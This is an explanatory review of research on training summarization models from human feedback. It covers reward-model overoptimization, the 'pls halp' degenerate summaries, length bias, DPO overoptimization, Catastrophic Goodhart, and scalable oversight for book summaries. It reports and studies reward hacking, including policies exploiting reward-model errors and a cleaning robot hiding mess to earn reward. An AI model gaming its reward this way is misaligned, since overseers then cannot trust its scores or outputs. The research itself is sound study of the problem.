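The new models followed the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. Each first learned to predict text from the internet, books and Wikipedia, then to imitate the filtered Reddit summaries. Both the policy and the reward model started from this supervised baseline. The reward model used the pairwise loss described earlier. The paper's text omitted a minus sign from the formula, which a later version restores.

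| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 1.3 or 6.7 billion |
| Policy starts from | GPT-2, usually with no training on summaries | Supervised baseline |
| Longest summary | 75 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Human judgments | 60,000 choices among four summaries | 64,832 choices between two |
| Collection | During training | In batches |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate |
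| Summaries written in training | 2 million | 1 million |

PPO encourages choices that turn out better than expected, so it needs an estimate of the reward to expect at each point in an unfinished summary. The value network supplies this estimate. In 2019 it shared its parameters with the policy, so adjusting the estimates also changed the policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that early in training this could partly destroy what the policy had learned before. They gave the value network its own parameters and started it as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score summaries. In a direct test, the separate networks reached a higher reward than a shared one.

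Training a policy this way takes a lot of memory because it requires running the policy, the value network and the reward model, all the same size, as well as the supervised baseline, which is needed to compute the KL penalty.

### Preferred to the posters' own summaries

The main measure was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won about 70% of the time.

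The 61% and 43% come from separate comparisons with the reference summaries. We can estimate how the two models would do against each other by using the assumption behind the reward model's loss, that preferences depend on the gap between two scores. Winning 61% of the time corresponds to a score 0.45 above the references, and winning 43% to a score 0.28 below them. The gap is 0.73, and σ(0.73) is about 0.67, so the small feedback model should beat the large supervised one about two times in three.

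The comparison was slightly unfair to the supervised baselines, because the team trained them at lower numerical precision than the other models and forgot to correct for it. The team estimated that the effect was smaller than that of a 20% increase in model size, far too little to matter against a tenfold difference in size.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models beat the supervised baselines on all four, with the largest gain in coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary includes). Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, compared with 20% of those from its supervised baseline and 23% of the human-written references. They still found some of the feedback model's summaries inaccurate.

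One short post is by a 20-year-old man asking what to do on a date at the beach. The supervised model's summary says that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. The feedback model's summary adds that it is his first ever date, that they will cycle there, and that he is "a bit nervous and excited". It includes more of the story but understates his nervousness, which the post describes as "really nervous". It also ends with "Thanks!", which he had written to his readers.

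Feedback no longer pushed the models strongly towards copying. The team measured copying as the share of a summary's pairs of adjacent words that also appear, in the same order, in the post. A summary made of copied sentences would score close to 100%. The larger feedback model scored 46.0%, slightly below its supervised baseline at 48.9%, and the smaller one scored 53.3%, slightly above its baseline at 49.0%.

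It is hard to say which change stopped the copying. Training the model to imitate reference summaries before it learned from feedback may have been enough, because the 2019 model trained in that order copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit. But the labelers' preferences seem to have changed too. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to that model's summary 75% of the time, while the 2020 labelers gave simple extracts from Reddit posts poor ratings.

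### How much of the gain was length

The labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. A longer summary can cover more of the post, so part of the 70% preference rate could be due to length.

To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It predicts the winner from two things, which policy wrote each summary and the ratio of their lengths, and can be written as

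P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + c · log(length_A / length_B))

where q is a quality score for each policy and c is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves only the difference in quality. With this correction, the larger model's win rate against the references fell from about 70% to about 65%. On the scale inside σ, its advantage fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of its lead over the references. The team's estimate for the gap between the feedback model and the supervised baseline of the same size was about a third.

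The correction assumes that extra length helps every policy equally, but the team's results on news articles suggest that a model that uses extra words well gains more from them. An extra 100 characters went with a rating 1.28 points higher for the small feedback model's summaries, but only 0.14 points higher for the references. Still, when the researchers grouped the Reddit summaries by length, the larger feedback model beat both the references and its supervised baseline at every length.

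It is also unclear whether length should be corrected for at all. The researchers defined a good summary as one that conveys the post to someone who can't read it, in fewer than 48 tokens. A model that fills the space with useful information is doing what they asked, and their instructions ranked concision only fifth. A reader who wants a one-line summary would disagree with their definition.

### News articles without training on news

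The team also had the Reddit-trained models summarize CNN/DM news articles. The models had seen news in their original training on internet text, but none of the human judgments or reinforcement learning used any.

| Summaries from | Average length in characters | Overall rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, shown examples but not trained on summaries | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, imitation on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
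| 6.7B, feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B, imitation on CNN/DM | 300 | 5.40 |
| People (references) | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, imitation on CNN/DM | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

The model that had only imitated Reddit summaries did slightly worse on news than a model of the same size with no summarization training. The feedback model did much better than both and nearly matched a model trained on CNN/DM itself, though its summaries were little more than half as long. This is good evidence that it learned something about summaries in general from the labelers' judgments, not just about relationship posts.

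OpenAI went further and announced that, with length controlled, the feedback model's summaries were rated above the human references. This result depends on the length chosen. By the paper's estimates, each extra 100 characters adds 0.87 points to the feedback model's rating and 0.14 to the references'. At 175 characters, the model's average, the references are slightly ahead, at about 5.35 to 5.25. The ratings are equal near 190 characters, and at 314, the references' average, the model would lead by about 6.5 to 5.5. That large lead is an extrapolation, because the model's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters and it hardly ever wrote one that long.

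Lead-3 still beat everything. In the published reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether this meant that the models were ineffective on news or that the dataset was unfit for serious research. The researchers' reading of the 143 judgments suggests that the dataset is much of the problem.

### The cost

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 GPUs running for a day. That is about 28 seconds on one GPU for each of the million practice summaries. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, plus a lot of the researchers' own. Even 2,000 hours of labeling would average nearly two minutes per comparison.

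A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this put the system beyond the reach of many researchers, especially as the team had presumably trained such models many times during development. OpenAI argued that the method was more cost-effective than making models bigger, since a small model trained on feedback could outperform a much larger one trained without it. This argument is most convincing for a widely used model, because the labeling is paid for only once, while a small model is cheaper every time it runs. For a single experiment, whether the method saves money depends on the cost of the labelers, which OpenAI did not publish.

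### The demonstrations nobody wrote

The supervised baselines learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. The feedback models learned from those too, but also from thousands of hours of judgments by trained and closely supervised labelers. The models therefore differed in both their training method and the amount of careful human work that went into it. The result could mean that training on comparisons works better than training on examples, or only that better data produces better models.

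To separate these, the team would have had to pay its labelers to write summaries for as many hours as they had spent on comparisons, then train a supervised model on the results. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said it was too expensive. If the labeling took 5,000 hours and a labeler needed ten minutes to read a post and write a careful summary, the same hours would have produced 30,000 demonstrations, about a quarter of the number of Reddit references but far better in quality.

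Such a baseline would probably have done better than the one in the paper. The supervised model got perfect scores for 20% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references, so imitation had already brought it close to the quality of its examples. Better examples should have raised it further, but the 2020 experiments don't show whether they would have closed the gap to 45%. OpenAI's researchers made a comparison of this kind a year later, with summaries of books.

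The researchers had reason to prefer comparisons even if demonstrations had worked as well on Reddit posts. They expected judging answers to remain practical when writing a good one takes rare skill or a very long time. That is plausible, but short summaries of Reddit posts are a poor test of it, since almost anyone can write one.

OpenAI said that its models had "likely not reached human-level performance" even though they beat the references, because the references were not the best summaries that people could write. Posters put little effort into a quick line under a long story, and they had no reason to follow the labelers' instructions.

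### Better data or reinforcement learning?

On the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *on learning to summarize* that OpenAI had combined two almost unrelated ideas. One was to collect human preferences and train a model to predict them. The other was to use reinforcement learning to make a language model's complete outputs score highly, which would work even with a score that didn't come from people. The result was good, but it was hard to tell how much each idea contributed.

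He also worried that the labelers who judged the final models were apparently the same people who had supplied the training data. People will naturally prefer a model trained on their own preferences to one trained on Reddit summaries. Ziegler's team had raised the same worry about its own evaluation. The 2020 team had a better answer to it, because in the final evaluation its labelers agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. But the researchers had also written the instructions and trained the labelers, so this is agreement with OpenAI's idea of a good summary, and nobody from outside the project judged the results.

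Commenters on the post tried to work out why the 2020 models were so much better than the 2019 ones. Both had a KL penalty, so that couldn't be the reason. One commenter thought the improvement came mostly from better labels and larger models. Another had tried OpenAI's earlier method on music, rating the output himself, and found that it didn't work well. He argued that label quality couldn't have been his problem, since nobody knew his taste better than he did. He suspected that the 2019 reward model was too small to pick up subtle preferences from the labels it had.

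The paper can't settle this, because the team changed nearly everything between the two projects and tested only some of the changes separately. The team tested the separate value network and measured how the reward model's accuracy depends on its size and the number of labels. But it had no labels collected in the 2019 way, so it could not measure how much the more careful labeling contributed. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the team had never tested its switch from online collection to batches, and another wanted a direct comparison with the 2019 system. NeurIPS also published a summary of the reviews, which described the work as having little technical novelty but strong results and a dataset that others would find useful.

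Nostalgebraist suggested doing without reinforcement learning. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a person could mark the one wrong word, and ordinary training could make it less likely. That would be simpler than having a person judge the whole text and a second model identify the wrong word. This seems sensible for invented facts, but the models trained on human feedback improved most in coverage, and a summary that leaves out the most important event may contain no bad word to mark.

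In an appendix to the paper, Stiennon and colleagues describe a way to use the reward model without reinforcement learning, which they call best-of-N. The supervised baseline writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. They found that when best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality. They didn't publish the figures for this comparison, but it suggests that the improvement came from the reward model and the human judgments behind it, and that PPO was only one possible way to use them. PPO does have a practical advantage, since a policy trained with it writes one summary per request, while best-of-64 has to write 64.

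## What happened when the reward model was optimized too hard

PPO and best-of-N both rely on accurate scores from the reward model, but those scores are unreliable for summaries unlike any that people have judged. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could push a policy towards higher scores before people began to like its summaries less.

### From better summaries to gibberish

The test used an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, a little under three quarters of the final number. The team then trained policies against it with different values of β, the weight of the KL penalty. The policy ended 3.8 nats from the supervised baseline with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats away at 0.07, and 19 nats away at 0.05. The most extreme policy was 250 nats away. Labelers compared summaries from these policies with the references.

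Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, even though the reward model still predicted that people would like them better. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences, so people liked the summaries from policies with higher average scores less.

The paper prints eight summaries from the policy at 250 nats. One, of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The other seven follow much the same template, whether the post is about a broken fridge or a secretive girlfriend. They describe somebody behaving badly "despite" something reasonable, followed by three question marks, and say this is "negatively effecting" some part of life. They then call the behavior "dumbass" and end with a plea for help,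 usually "pls halp". All eight misspell "thought" the same way.

The researchers noted that these summaries still give the rough gist of the post. The policy had learned a formula that fits the person, the problem, the harm and the request for advice into the allowed length, and the reward model scored that formula highly.

A distance of 250 nats is very large for a text of at most 48 tokens. It averages more than 5 nats per token, which makes each token, on average, about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the baseline. At 19 nats, the factor is about 1.5. The team trained the two final policies against later reward models with β at 0.05, and they ended 18 and 14 nats from their baselines.

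### ROUGE fails sooner

The team also tested whether a learned reward holds up better than ROUGE. Best-of-N suits this comparison because it uses only the ranking of the summaries, so the two scores' different scales don't matter. The 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a post. The team picked the best by ROUGE or by one of three reward models, and labelers judged the chosen summaries. The quality of summaries picked by ROUGE peaked sooner than that of summaries picked by any of the reward models, and at a much lower level.

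ROUGE picked worse summaries than the reward models in this test, even though it compared the candidates with a human-written summary of every post and the reward models used only the post.

Best-of-N never produced anything like the summaries at 250 nats, and it couldn't have. The KL divergence between best-of-N and the model that writes the candidates is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which comes to 6.6 nats for N = 2,048. Reaching 250 nats would take about e^251 summaries per post. Best-of-N can only pick from what the baseline already writes now and then, whereas PPO changes the model a little at every step and the changes add up.

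### What the reward model had learned

The reward model was a reasonable judge of ordinary summaries. Its training comparisons did not include summaries of news articles, but on pairs of them the final 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with a labeler 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%).

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule "pick the longer summary" agreed with labelers on 62.4% of the same pairs. The paper's main text reports 62.4% for the smaller reward model, but the full table in the appendix gives that model 64.8% and the length rule 62.4%, so the main text probably used the wrong column. On Reddit summaries written by the smaller supervised baseline, the reward model had clearly learned more than length, since it agreed with labelers 70.8% of the time, against 54.4% for the length rule.

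Agreement was lower when both summaries came from the best policy, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model. The reward model agreed with labelers 62.3% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. As summaries improve, the differences between them get harder to judge, and a policy has less to learn from.

The team also built pairs in which one summary was better by design. In one set, they reversed the roles of the people in a summary, an error that ROUGE-1 can't detect. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one 92.9%. For another set, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries. The larger model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

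Some of these edits changed only a word or two. One replaced "a guy" with "my ex" in a summary about pining for someone, which raised the reward model's score by 0.69. Another corrected a summary of a post in which a friend smashes the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, changing the loss of "a good friend" to the loss of a phone. This correction lowered the score by 0.64, which corresponds to a prediction that about 65% of people would prefer the wrong version.

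The reward model's clearest fault was a bias towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time (66.0% and 76.2% in the appendix). When an edit improved a summary by lengthening it, the model scored it higher about as often as people preferred it, at 89.2% and 88.6% in the appendix. The bias therefore matters mainly once a policy can improve its summaries only by shortening them.

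The team also made deliberately bad summaries by adding "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger reward model scored the original higher 74.5% of the time. The smaller one did so only 34.3% of the time, so it usually preferred the summary with the irrelevant question. Relationship posts, which dominate the dataset, often do ask for advice, so this is an easy mistake to learn. The policy at 250 nats was trained against an earlier reward model of this smaller size, and all of its printed summaries end by begging for help. The same weakness probably explains both results, though the paper doesn't connect them.

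A larger reward model did worse than a smaller one on at least one test. When the models scored a post's title and the same title written twice, the smaller model gave the single title the higher score 84.6% of the time, and the larger one did so 58.4% of the time.

The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to see what would improve them. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the data and by about 1.8 with each doubling of the model's size. If those rates continued, another 5 points would take about 1.5 million comparisons or a model about seven times as large, which is a reason to prefer bigger reward models over more labels. But the held-out comparisons contain the same kinds of summaries as the training data, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to how a reward model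 will score the strange text that a heavily optimized policy writes.

### Why high scores stopped meaning good summaries

The scores became unreliable because training searches for summaries that score highly, and a summary can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Early in training, the policy finds many real improvements. Later, the remaining improvements are small, and the policy can reach more overrated summaries as it moves further from the baseline.

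The overrated summaries were mostly unlike the data the reward model was trained on. Only about 2,600 of the early model's 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy was 1.8 nats from its baseline. The other optimized summaries came from best-of-N, at no more than 3.2 nats. Nobody had judged a summary in the "pls halp" style, so the data didn't train the reward model to score it low.

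To fix this, the team had people judge the new policies' summaries. For the last generation of reward models, it added more than 17,000 comparisons, about 12,000 of which included a summary from a policy trained against the early reward model, at distances of up to 19 nats. The team then trained the final policies against the updated reward models, and these policies stayed within a similar distance. This method only works for mistakes that appear in the summaries people judge, and it has to be repeated whenever the policy changes.

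### Measuring the decline without people

The 2020 experiment covered a handful of policies because each measurement took many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the need for human judgments by using an OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its score as the truth and called it the "gold" reward. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and held back a tenth for testing. Then they optimized policies against a proxy and measured the gold score at every stage.

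The prompts came from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions. They covered a broad range of tasks, and the answers were not summaries. The results therefore concern the method in general and may not hold for summarization.

The researchers set the gold score so that the starting policy averages zero and the scores have a standard deviation of one. They measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, because for small changes KL grows with the square of the change. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

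best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

For both methods, α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. This β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Both α and β differ between the two methods.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero, so log d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so the gold score is β times d. (The caption to one of the paper's graphs gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The table gives a worked example for each method, using invented numbers.

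| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| Example values | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Peak in the example | 6.25 nats, score 1.25 | 20 nats, score 1.79 |
| Whole gain lost in the example | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt. With these values, reinforcement learning peaks close to where the final 2020 policies stopped. If the same curve held at 250 nats, the gold score would be −1.65, much worse than before training.

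In the reinforcement learning formula, the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small improvement in the reward model moves the peak a long way. If β drops from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves from 20 nats to 41, and its height rises from 1.79 to 2.24. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did have a smaller β, while α stayed nearly the same. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help the way 8,000 different ones did.

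A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is flawed because its slope is infinite at d = 0, and the researchers said it probably doesn't hold near that point. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

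These curves are averages, and the gold score for a single question can rise and fall as the proxy chooses from more answers. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which scored higher than the sponge.

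### What a KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty. At any given distance from the initial policy, adding one raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty only made training settle sooner at a point on the same curve of gold score against distance, much like stopping the run early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

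If that result holds for summaries, then changing β in 2020 changed where on the curve training stopped, but not how good the best summaries could be. The reward model's score keeps rising past the right stopping point, so it can't be used to find that point. Stiennon's team could see the decline because it paid people to compare the summaries.

The researchers offered two explanations for the shape of the curves. The first is that the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, so a search for high scores selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If both are normally distributed and vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This effect makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make quality fall. The second explanation, which can account for a fall, is that the relation between score and quality breaks down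 outside the training data. If longer answers were always better in the data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers credited most of the decline to this second effect, and their length example matches the bias in the 2020 reward model.

They also worked out what their formula implies for collecting fresh judgments as training goes on. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

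R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, β · d · log k, is the benefit of retraining. For a fixed distance, each round adds less than the one before, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports shrinking gains. If the distance can grow too, the formula gives an absurd result, because k rounds would multiply the highest attainable score by k without limit. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and wrote that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, which they did not measure.

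The design also leaves out the errors people make when they pick a summary that only looks accurate, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. The 2020 experiment used real people, so it included some of these errors.

### The same curve without a reward model

Later methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on human comparisons without building a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used the Reddit summarization data to test whether these methods can still overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters by DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of penalty for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

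Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With the weaker penalties, results peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then worsened. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, though, so this is good evidence that quality rises and then falls, but not that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

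Using GPT-4 as the judge is a weakness because language models tend to favor machine-written summaries. A constant bias of that kind would raise or lower the whole curve without producing a peak in the middle. But a judge that penalized unusual wording more than people do could exaggerate the fall.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was the most robust. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC. The smaller models also relied more on length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline in summary quality. Among models of the same size, how accurately a model ranked the human comparisons had no clear relation to how good its summaries were, so accuracy is a poor guide to quality here too.

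Rafailov and colleagues explained the decline with a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The training loss depends only on how probable A is relative to B, so it is the same whether the model gives A and B 50% each or gives them 1% each and puts the other 98% on C. Real prompts have far more unjudged answers than judged ones, and the comparisons don't control how much probability the unjudged ones receive. With a separate reward model, the problem arises when that model overrates unjudged answers. In direct methods, the policy can shift probability to them without anyone having scored them.

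*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) ran a similar test on the Reddit data, using a gold reward model to supply the preferences and judge the results. It found that earlier remedies for direct methods were not enough and proposed importance sampling, which weights training examples by how likely the current model is to write them.

### Several reward models instead of one

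If a policy exploits the mistakes of one reward model, it might help to train several and combine their scores. When one model overrates a summary by accident, the others are unlikely to make the same mistake, so the combined score would be lower.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that training a policy against one reward model did not improve its score from another reward model trained on the same data, so the policy had learned something particular to its own reward model. Ensembles of reward models reduced the problem, and they worked better when the models were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the models made similar mistakes on some kinds of bad output.

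The bias towards length in 2020 was probably one of these shared mistakes. The labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, so every model in an ensemble trained on their choices would learn to score length highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes what may be a similar case, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If people had preferred apologetic answers in the training data, several reward models trained on that data would all have scored apologies highly. The paper proposes continually updating the reward model with information from inside the policy. In a small comparison of eight overoptimized outputs with eight normal ones, the policy's internal states differed clearly between the two groups.

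Running several large reward models also takes a lot of computation. Researchers have tried to reduce this by having the models share most of their parameters or by averaging the parameters of several models into one, according to *UMM-RM* (2025). *PIRA* (2025) says many of these methods are complex and hard to apply in practice, but it is also promoting a simpler method of its own.

### How far the labels can take a policy

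Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They concluded that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance the policy may move from its starting point, in nats.

The argument treats training as picking good answers from a large pool whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K nats of one that picks without knowing the quality can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K). The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the expected advantage of the best of them over the average grows only as the square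 root of log M. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further from the starting policy no longer improves quality and risks overoptimization.

If this is right, labels have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, about 0.7 nats, to the useful distance. The natural log of the 64,832 comparisons used in 2020 is 11.1, so doubling them would raise the achievable gain by about 3%. The final 2020 policies ended at similar distances, 14 and 18 nats from their baselines. This may be a coincidence, because the theory doesn't specify the constants and reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement.

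Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimized with best-of-N and by directly reweighting the possible answers, not with PPO. They also assumed that the pairs for comparison are chosen in advance, without any information about which answers are good. Stiennon's group used such information when it sent new policies' summaries to labelers, and a well-chosen batch of comparisons may help more than the rule predicts.

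### When a KL penalty can't help

Both the rule and the KL penalty work best when very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are not. If errors are light-tailed, meaning the chance of a large error shrinks very quickly with its size, weakening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily good. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that chance shrinks slowly, some policies can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the model they started from.

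A made-up case illustrates the second result. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t², so one answer in a trillion is overrated by more than a million points. A policy could behave exactly like the starting model 99.9% of the time and give one of those rare answers the other 0.1%. Its average reward would rise by at least 1,000 points, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.02 nats (0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²)). With β at 0.05, the penalty would be a thousandth of a point. Nearly all its answers would be the same as before, so on average they would be no better. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 500,000 nats.

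Kwa and colleagues then searched for extreme scores in real reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. They warned that future sources of reward may behave differently, since heavy-tailed quantities are common elsewhere. Their theory also describes what an ideal optimizer could do, whereas PPO learns only from answers the policy writes and would be very unlikely to come across a one-in-a-trillion answer.

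The theory predicts that when the reward model's errors are light-tailed, a weaker penalty leads to better policies, yet quality fell in both the 2020 and the 2022 experiments. This is probably because a real reward model's errors depend on features such as length, instead of falling randomly on good and bad answers. A policy can exploit those features gradually, so its summaries can keep getting worse even if the reward model never makes a very large error.

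A policy may also get worse without changing much. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and tested it on 320 others. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points while its reward rose. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and became full of citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th training steps, when the recorded KL was still below 0.01.

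The overall fall is far too large to be chance, but the early fall is only 14 questions and could be. The KL figure may also be an average per token, as some training software reports it. If so, the total for a long legal answer could be hundreds of times larger. Even so, a KL limit that was safe for 48-token summaries may not be safe for a different task or reward.

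## 2021: dividing a book so that people can judge its summary

In 2020, the researchers could see when a policy got worse because a labeler needed only a few minutes to read a Reddit post and compare two summaries of it. But in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, reported that their labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarize it. The team divided the work so that labelers could supervise the training without reading whole books.

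The team estimated that collecting training data on whole books would have taken over 50 times as long per example. A whole book would have taken a labeler thirteen hours, while a summary for one part of the divided task usually took 10 to 15 minutes. In the time the project spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 books. Study guides on the internet cover only a few hundred well-known titles.

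The estimate applies to writing summaries. Most of the time goes to reading, and one reading could serve for several summaries or comparisons. Wu's team considered having labelers write several summaries per book but found it hard to get distinct ones. Comparing summaries would avoid that problem. If a labeler judged 30 pairs after reading a book, the reading would come to 24 minutes per pair. That is still several times as long as a comparison took on the divided task, and all 30 judgments would concern the same book.

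The models came from the GPT-3 family, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and could handle only 2,048 tokens at once, including the summary. The average book in the training set was about 60 times that length.

### Scalable oversight

Wu's team presented the book project as an attempt at scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are difficult or time-consuming for people to evaluate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated the problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers want a result that would satisfy the user after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can inspect the office for that long after every training run, so they rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt is not trained to treat a stray phone differently from a candy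 wrapper, and it can earn its reward by hiding the mess.

One remedy Amodei and colleagues suggested was to train a model on a limited number of examples to predict the expensive judgment. The reward models of 2019 and 2020 did this for summaries. This extends human judgments to more outputs, but those judgments must still be sound. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes the cost of frequent human evaluation from the difficulty of evaluating complex behavior at all, and lists book summarization as an example of the second problem.

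*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a more demanding definition from 2022, in which the systems may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. Any of the labelers could summarize a novel with enough time, so that task doesn't fit the 2022 definition. This makes books a convenient test, because researchers can pay a few people to read the whole book at the end and find out whether the cheaper supervision worked.

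### Two proposals for supervising hard tasks

The book project drew on two proposals from 2018, and their lead authors, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, managed the team that carried it out.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the AI system being trained, and works out an answer from the replies. The system then learns to give that answer directly. At first its replies are random, so it can learn only what the person can answer unaided. Once it has learned those answers, it can help the person with slightly harder questions, which it then learns to answer too. If every question is split into three subquestions and the process goes ten levels deep, the system ends up imitating a person with about 59,000 helpers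 (3¹⁰) at the lowest level.

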